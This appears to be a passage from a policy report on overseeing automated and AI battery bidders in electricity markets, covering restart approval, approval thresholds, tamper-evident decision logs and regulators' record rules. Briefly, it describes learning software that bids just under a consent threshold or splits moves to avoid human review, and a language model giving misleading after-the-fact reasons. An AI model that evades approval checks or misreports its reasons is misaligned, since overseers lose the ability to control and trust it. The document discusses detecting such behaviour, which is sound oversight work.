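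Nord Pool wants companies to write down who can trigger the stop, who approves the restart, and how they will know that the fault is gone. It leaves open whether stopping should need a second person's approval, but warns against a long confirmation process while the algorithm is causing problems.

Anyone on shift should be able to stop the software alone, because a needless stop only costs some profit. Restarting it too early repeats the fault, so a restart should require two people, at least one of whom has no stake in that day's trading profit. The software could return with a reduced mandate, like the one it had after its first release.

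### Ways around an approval threshold

If offers above $1,000 need consent, a trader may bid $999 to save time. Software that learns from its results may also settle on $999, because bids referred for consent go in late or not at all and so earn less. The company can check for this by counting bids just below the threshold before and after introducing it. A sudden cluster between $900 and $999 needs an explanation.

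Software can also avoid needing approval by splitting a large move into small ones. If moving more than 20 MW to a higher price band requires consent, five moves of 19 MW shift 95 MW without it. The rule should apply to the total moved for a given interval across all rebids.

Random checks help with both problems, because the software can't predict which bids someone will review. Suppose 5 per cent of the bids that don't need approval have been shaped to avoid the threshold. A reviewer who checks ten of these bids at random each day has a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one shaped bid within a week. The reviewer may not recognise it, but can spend an hour on each bid if necessary.

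No internal reviewer can see the whole market. Each of the five owners in the earlier example could approve holding back 9 MW for a plausible reason without knowing about the other four, so internal approval can't replace a market monitor's check of the total amount held back.

The reviewer may also want the harmful bid to go through. JPMorgan's own staff designed its bids and expected to profit from them, so a further approval from the same trading desk would not have stopped them. An internal approver can catch errors and clear breaches of the rules, but is much less likely to reject a lawful bid that makes money by raising the price.

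### Ofgem's proposal and the dispute over certification

Outside checks are the obvious response to this conflict of interest. Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has taken a cautious approach. Its *AI assurance* (June 2026) asked companies how they show that AI used in areas including trading works as intended. Assurance here means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets criteria such as legal requirements and the company's own policies. It lists options including stress tests, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, incident reports and third-party audits.

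Ofgem has since proposed good-practice guidance in its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. Such guidance wouldn't require anyone to obtain a certificate. It would add to Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), whose second edition already responds to the growing use of AI agents.

A strict certificate would be hard to define now. Ofgem's early discussions pointed to a lack of agreement on what evidence is enough and to limited methods for monitoring AI systems in real time. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ofgem AI assurance call for input consultation response* also reports that the energy sector has no shared understanding of what good assurance is. Some internal auditors are still trying to find out where their own organisations use AI.

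The AER's suggestion that companies certify each model went further, but it is now on hold. Fluence replied that certification would be "cumbersome, time consuming, and expensive" without improving transparency or accountability. Neoen told the AER that external requirements would make it harder for it to respond to changing market conditions, and that robust internal testing is already standard practice. The wording Fluence quotes includes no mention of an outside body issuing the certificates, so Neoen may have objected to a stricter rule than the AER had in mind.

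The industry's objection is strongest for software that changes often, because owners might delay fixes to avoid the paperwork. It is weaker against a periodic audit of the approval process. If companies already test their software as thoroughly as Neoen says, showing an auditor the test reports should cost them fairly little.

Fluence also argues that regulators should judge the bids and leave the choice of tools to companies. But the bid alone may not show whether a battery's high offer is harmful, so the regulator may also need to know how the software produced it. The Australian Financial Markets Association considers it premature for the AER to write guidance on autobidders before the Australian Energy Market Commission finishes its own work on them. It points to principles from financial markets under which the trading company remains responsible for every transaction and must have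 adequate controls over its systems. Those principles would cover both simple algorithms and AI, but they do not specify who checks that the controls are adequate.

An auditor could ask the company to show, for a sample of ten software changes and 50 referred bids from the past year, what the approver saw, how long each decision took, and whether anyone rejected any of them. An approver who accepted all 50 bids within a few seconds each isn't supervising the software, even if the written procedure requires it.

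## Keeping decision logs that reveal alteration

An auditor can check how long an approver spent on a bid only if the company recorded the time. An investigator has the harder task of finding out why a bid changed when it did. Investigators often ask this months later, when staff know what happened to the price and may want to revise their account. A decision log therefore has to let somebody rerun the decision, and a good design also lets an outsider detect later changes to the log.

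### One rebid as a log entry

Suppose a battery is offering 80 MW at $300 per MWh for 7 p.m. At 6:50 p.m., AEMO raises its price forecast for 7:45 p.m. from $280 to $4,000 because of a storm. The software proposes moving the 80 MW to the $5,000 band, and a trader approves. With invented figures, the log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Times | AEMO's forecast 18:50:05; received 18:50:09; bid proposed 18:50:21; approved 18:51:50; sent 18:51:52 |
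| Trigger | Value of stored energy changed by more than $50 |
| Market data | AEMO's five-minute forecast of 18:50, saved in full |
| Battery | 120 MWh stored and 80 MW available, from the control system |
| Forecast used | $4,000 at 7:45 p.m., previously $280 |
| Software | Version 4.2.1, with a code that identifies the exact files |
| Settings | Consent needed above $1,000; full discharge assumed to lower the price by $10 |
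| Limit checks | Volume, price band and late move passed; price referred for consent |
| Bid | 80 MW moved from $300 to $5,000 for 7 p.m. |
| Approval | Named trader, with a copy of the screen the trader saw |
| Reason sent to AEMO | Five-minute price forecast for 19:45 up from $280 to $4,000 |

Several of these fields match what Australian sellers already send with a rebid. The AER's *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline*, last updated in October 2024, asks for the reason in up to 500 characters, a category (plant, AEMO forecast, financial or error), and the times when the event occurred, the seller learned of it, and the seller decided to rebid. If several events prompted the rebid, the seller gives the most important one and adds "see log".

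The separate times matter because sellers must rebid as soon as practicable after learning of a change. The AER is unlikely to accept convenience or commercial advantage as a reason for delay, since a late rebid leaves competitors less time to respond. In the example, 107 seconds passed between AEMO's forecast and the rebid, and human review took 89 of them. A company whose software holds every bid until 240 seconds into the interval, as in pdView's example, should record why it waits.

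The software should also log each decision to leave a bid unchanged. AEMO's records show every rebid but not these decisions, and leaving capacity priced at $15,000 through a price spike may be withholding.

### Rerunning the decision

To rerun the decision, an investigator installs version 4.2.1, confirms that the files are the right ones, loads the saved data and settings, and runs the calculation. If the software again proposes 80 MW at $5,000, the log contains everything that determined the bid. If it proposes a different bid, something is missing or wrong.

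The investigator can then change one input at a time. If the software leaves the bid at $300 when the investigator restores the earlier forecast of $280, the new forecast caused the bid to change.

This works only if the company saved the exact data the software used. A weather service may overwrite its old forecasts, so a link to the latest version is useless a year later. The investigator also needs the optimiser's time limit, because an optimiser that stops after ten seconds can reach a different answer on a faster computer.

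A learned policy requires more records. The company has to save the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and any recent history the model had in memory. If the policy picks bids partly at random, the company also needs the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence) and the position in that sequence. Suppose a policy gives a 70 per cent chance to the $300 bid and 30 per cent to the $5,000 bid, and it picked $5,000. Without the seed, a rerun would produce the wrong bid 70 per cent of the time.

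Storage is rarely an obstacle for a small model. Five million weights at four bytes each take up 20 megabytes, so saving a new version every night for five years takes about 37 gigabytes. A large language model hosted by another company is harder to preserve, because the host may change or withdraw it. The bidding company can save the full instructions and reply, but it may not be able to repeat the calculation. Whoever approves such a bidder should know this before its release.

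Rerunning a learned policy shows which inputs changed the bid, but it does not produce a written rule. To find out why the policy learned to respond that way, investigators also need the training objective, the training data and earlier versions.

A software provider may refuse to hand over its source code or weights. The owner can keep the identifying code for those files and require the provider to store them and rerun them for a regulator. That duty has to outlast the contract, or the owner may lose the evidence when it changes provider.

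In a newsletter on the revised REMIT, Nord Pool (2024) recommends that companies always be able to "backtrack and explain" what an algorithm did, including how it set prices and volumes. It also says that traders don't have to know every detail of the algorithm, but they need documents showing its logic and assumptions. A log that supports reruns is the most convincing way to meet this standard, because a written description may be outdated or wrong.

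### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code. No one has publicly shown a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code, so in practice the code identifies the file.

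In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), r(t))

Here r(t) is the log entry at step *t*, h(t) is its hash and H is the hash function. Because every hash depends on the one before it, a change to one entry alters all the hashes that follow.

A toy function makes this easy to follow. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the value of stored energy in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. If the chain starts at 123, the first hash is 7 × 123 + 280 = 1,141, which becomes 141. Suppose somebody later changes the second entry from $450 to $480:

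| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Value after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $280 | 141 | $280 | 141 |
| 2 | $450 | 437 | $480 | 467 |
| 3 | $310 | 369 | $310 | 579 |

If the editor changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 467 where the log has 437. But an editor who controls the log can also replace the later hashes, so that the chain runs 141, 467, 579 and is consistent. An ordinary computer can do this quickly for a year of entries, so a hash chain kept only within the company offers little protection against tampering by the company.

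The company therefore has to give recent hashes to an outside party, such as an auditor or a regulator. If that party has a final hash of 369 and the company produces a log whose final hash is 579, somebody has changed at least one entry. A forger could defeat the toy function by also changing the third entry to $100, which brings the final hash back to 369. With SHA-256, finding a second change that restores the original hash is impractical.

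The outside party doesn't need to see the log. A hash does not reveal the entry it was computed from, as long as each entry includes a long random number. Without that number, someone could guess the contents and check whether the hash matched.

An outside copy can't reveal changes made before the company lodged it. If the company lodges one hash at 4 a.m., staff have nine hours to rewrite the record of what happened at 7 p.m. Lodging a hash every five minutes instead takes only about 9 kilobytes a day. Lodging it before the interval begins is better still, because the company then commits to its reasons before it knows the price. An Australian seller might put the hash's 64 characters in the rebid's reason field, which would leave 436 for the reason and give AEMO the outside copy. The AER and AEMO would have to agree to that use.

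A dishonest company could also keep two chains for the same plant, lodge each with a different party, and later produce whichever looked better. To prevent this, companies should name one outside party for each plant in advance.

Staff correct an honest mistake in a tamper-evident log by adding an entry that refers to the old one, so that both remain. This fits the AER's guidance that, if it is too late to correct an error in a rebid by sending another, the seller should describe the error in its log and alert the regulator within two business days.

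### Write-once storage and blockchains

Whoever controls a computer can usually change or destroy the logs on it. Vendors often describe logs as immutable, but this is accurate only if it means that others can detect an alteration.

Write-once storage blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting a file until a set date, which protects the log from accidents and from most employees. But an outsider has to trust whoever runs the storage, because an administrator could create a second store and present it as the original. A hash chain with an outside copy would expose that substitution, but it can't bring back a log that somebody has deleted. A company can use both methods at modest cost, so that each covers the other's weakness.

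A blockchain is a hash chain that many parties copy, with rules for agreeing on the next entry. It is useful when there is nobody all the parties trust to hold the record. Electricity markets already have a market operator and a regulator that can hold hashes, so a blockchain adds little. Posting a daily hash on a public blockchain is a reasonable way to get an extra outside copy, but posting the full log there would show competitors how the company bids. A blockchain also doesn't ensure that the entries are true.

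### What the rules require

The record-keeping rules described here cover what a company records and how long it keeps the records, but none of them requires a log to be immutable or tamper-evident.

| Source | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| REMIT Article 5a | Strategies, limits, controls and tests, for five years | Yes |
| EU reporting regulation of 2026 | Exchanges keep the data they report for at least five years | Yes |
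| Australia's National Electricity Rules | A record made at the time for each late rebid | Yes |
| AER bulletin of August 2026 | The program's instructions, triggers and thresholds | No |

Article 5a requires records good enough for a regulator to monitor compliance, but it doesn't list the inputs behind each bid. Nord Pool's best-practice guide recommends keeping enough detail to reconstruct which version of the software was active at a given time and who approved it. It suggests a change log that records what changed, when and why, and who made and approved the change.

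The guide also says that a company may not need its own log of orders if it can get one from the exchange. That is reasonable for proving which orders the company sent, but an exchange's log doesn't record the forecast, stored energy or settings behind them. A company that relied on it would struggle to explain its algorithm's actions as Nord Pool's newsletter recommends.

Australia's rules are more specific about individual bids. A seller that rebids shortly before an interval must record the circumstances that led to the rebid, its reasons for making it, when the triggering event occurred, and when it first learned of that event. The AER expects this record to be more detailed than the reason sent to AEMO. If several triggers led to the rebid, the record should give the time and details of each. The seller can keep the information in several places, as long as the record shows where.

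The AER accepts in its bulletin that automatic logs can serve as these records if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each bidding decision. The seller should also note any standing instructions to its provider. Accepting logs is sensible because writing notes for thousands of rebids is burdensome.

A spreadsheet that staff can edit could meet the wording of most of these rules. But the Australian record must be made at the time of the rebid, and a hash lodged that evening is much better proof of this than a date typed into a spreadsheet.

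### The EU's algorithm identifier

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/256* (2026) adds an "Algorithm ID" to the details that companies and exchanges report for standard contracts. The field will hold the identification code of the algorithm that placed the order or concluded the trade. It applies from 29 October 2027, and reports are due within two working days.

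According to ACER's *Open letter on the implications of Regulation (EU) 2026/256 on data reporting* (2026), the trading company has to supply the code if the exchange doesn't know it. The exchange must then keep it for at least five years. The company has no legal duty to keep the data it supplied, but ACER notes that the company may want to, because it remains responsible for the data's accuracy.

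The identifier may be less precise than its name suggests. In the draft format that ACER consulted on in 2026, the code was an optional text field with a prefix for the algorithm's general purpose, such as asset management or risk management. It didn't have to change whenever the settings changed. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, welcomed that flexibility in its response, *ACER 1st wave consultation on REMIT Implementing Regulation technical guidance* (2026), but opposed the prefix. It argued that companies can't always separate these purposes and that the prefix would give regulators little useful information.

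Eurelectric is probably right about the prefix, since a battery's software may manage the battery and the owner's risk in a single calculation. But a regulator can't determine from a simple code which version was running either, because two bids could carry the same code even if the company had retrained the model or doubled its price-impact assumption between them. The company's log therefore has to link each code and time to an exact version and its settings.

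Even so, the identifier is more informative than the AB tag that the AER proposed for automated rebids and then postponed. That tag would have shown that an autobidder made the rebid, but not which autobidder.

### What an intact log can hide

A hash chain does not detect entries that were false when they were written. If the battery holds 120 MWh but the log records 40 MWh, the chain will still be intact, and a high offer will look more reasonable because the remaining energy seems scarce. To detect the false entry, an investigator needs an independent measurement, such as the battery's charge level that AEMO publishes after the trading day.

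Missing entries are easier to find if the entries are numbered and every interval has one. An investigator can also check the log against AEMO's list of rebids. A rebid with no entry means the log is incomplete or somebody bid through another system.

A stated reason can be accurate without being the cause. Suppose a rebid moves 40 MW from $90 to $300, and the software gives the reason as a 50 MW rise in AEMO's demand forecast. The forecast did rise. At the same time, the software learned that the region's other batteries were nearly empty. The investigator reruns the decision four times:

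| Demand forecast | Other batteries | Does the software move the 40 MW? |
|---|---|---|
| New | Nearly empty | Yes |
| Old | Nearly empty | Yes |
| New | Full | No |
| Old | Full | No |

The other batteries' low charge caused the rebid, and the demand forecast made no difference. Testing both inputs matters because if the third run had also produced a "yes", either change alone would have been enough, and the stated reason would have been defensible.

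The real cause may be lawful, since stored energy is worth more when other batteries are empty. But the seller gave AEMO the wrong reason, perhaps because its software always cites the latest forecast change. A language model that writes reasons after the calculation could make the same mistake and make it sound more convincing. A company can guard against this by generating the reason from the inputs that changed the bid, and by rerunning the calculation for a sample of bids to check the reasons given.

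The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) says there is currently no way to tell whether a generator has a legitimate reason for rebidding or simply wants more profit. This is nearly true for an outsider who sees only a short text field. Reruns would let the AER test the stated reason, but they would not settle whether the rebid was acceptable, because a seller can give a truthful reason and still be trying to raise its profit.

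A log is also of little use if nobody reads it, but one battery produces about 105,000 five-minute entries a year, far more than a compliance officer can examine. The company can rerun the previous day's decisions automatically each night and send a person only the mismatches and a random sample. People still notice things that automatic checks miss. Nord Pool's market surveillance team concluded 78 cases in 2024 up to early December, and 26 of them began with a tip-off.

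### Combining several companies' logs

Some conduct cannot be detected from any single log. In the price-impact mistake described earlier, for example, software attributes to one battery a price fall that several batteries caused together. An owner who sees the $10 setting from the first example in its log could find it plausible, because the price did fall by $10 the last time its battery discharged. Only the combined logs would show that the provider's other batteries discharged at the same time.

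Combined logs can also reveal when companies use the same software under different brand names. If two companies record the same hash for their model files, the regulator can tell that they are running identical files without seeing the code. Any difference changes the hash, so companies should hash the model and the settings separately. Otherwise, a different price limit for one client would hide the match.

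With saved policies from several companies, a regulator could run them against one another in a simulated market. It could force one bidder to undercut and check whether the others respond with a punish-and-forgive pattern. One company's log isn't enough for this test because it doesn't contain the rivals' policies. The results would be more relevant than those from a test against invented rivals, but they would still depend on how well the simulator matched the market.

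Small clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order when investigators compare companies' logs. Suppose one company rebids at 18:50:10 and its rival responds two seconds later. If the first company's clock is three seconds fast, the response appears to come first. Investigators can use the times AEMO received the bids to align the logs.

Evidence of the owner's motive may be in another company's records or another part of its own business. A battery's log won't show how much a high price earns for a gas plant owned by the same group. From October 2027, companies in the EU with forward electricity positions of at least 600 GWh a year must report them every quarter, which will help regulators see such incentives. Companies below that threshold are exempt. A battery that sells 200 MWh every day would reach only 73 GWh a year, even if its owner sold all of it in advance.

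Regulators need the information in decision logs, but it should be kept from rival sellers. Published bids show what a seller did. A decision log also shows how the seller's software values stored energy and what it would do in situations that haven't arisen, such as a rival undercutting its price. Giving competitors that information could make coordination much easier than AEMO's publication of battery charge levels did.

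In Australia, if a company gives the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) extra information to support a rebid, the AER must pass it on to other market participants who ask, except for anything the company can reasonably claim is confidential. The company should mark its forecasts, settings and model files as confidential when it hands them over. If it has lodged a hash for every log entry, it can also prove that one entry has not been altered by supplying that entry and the previous hash, without disclosing the rest of the log.
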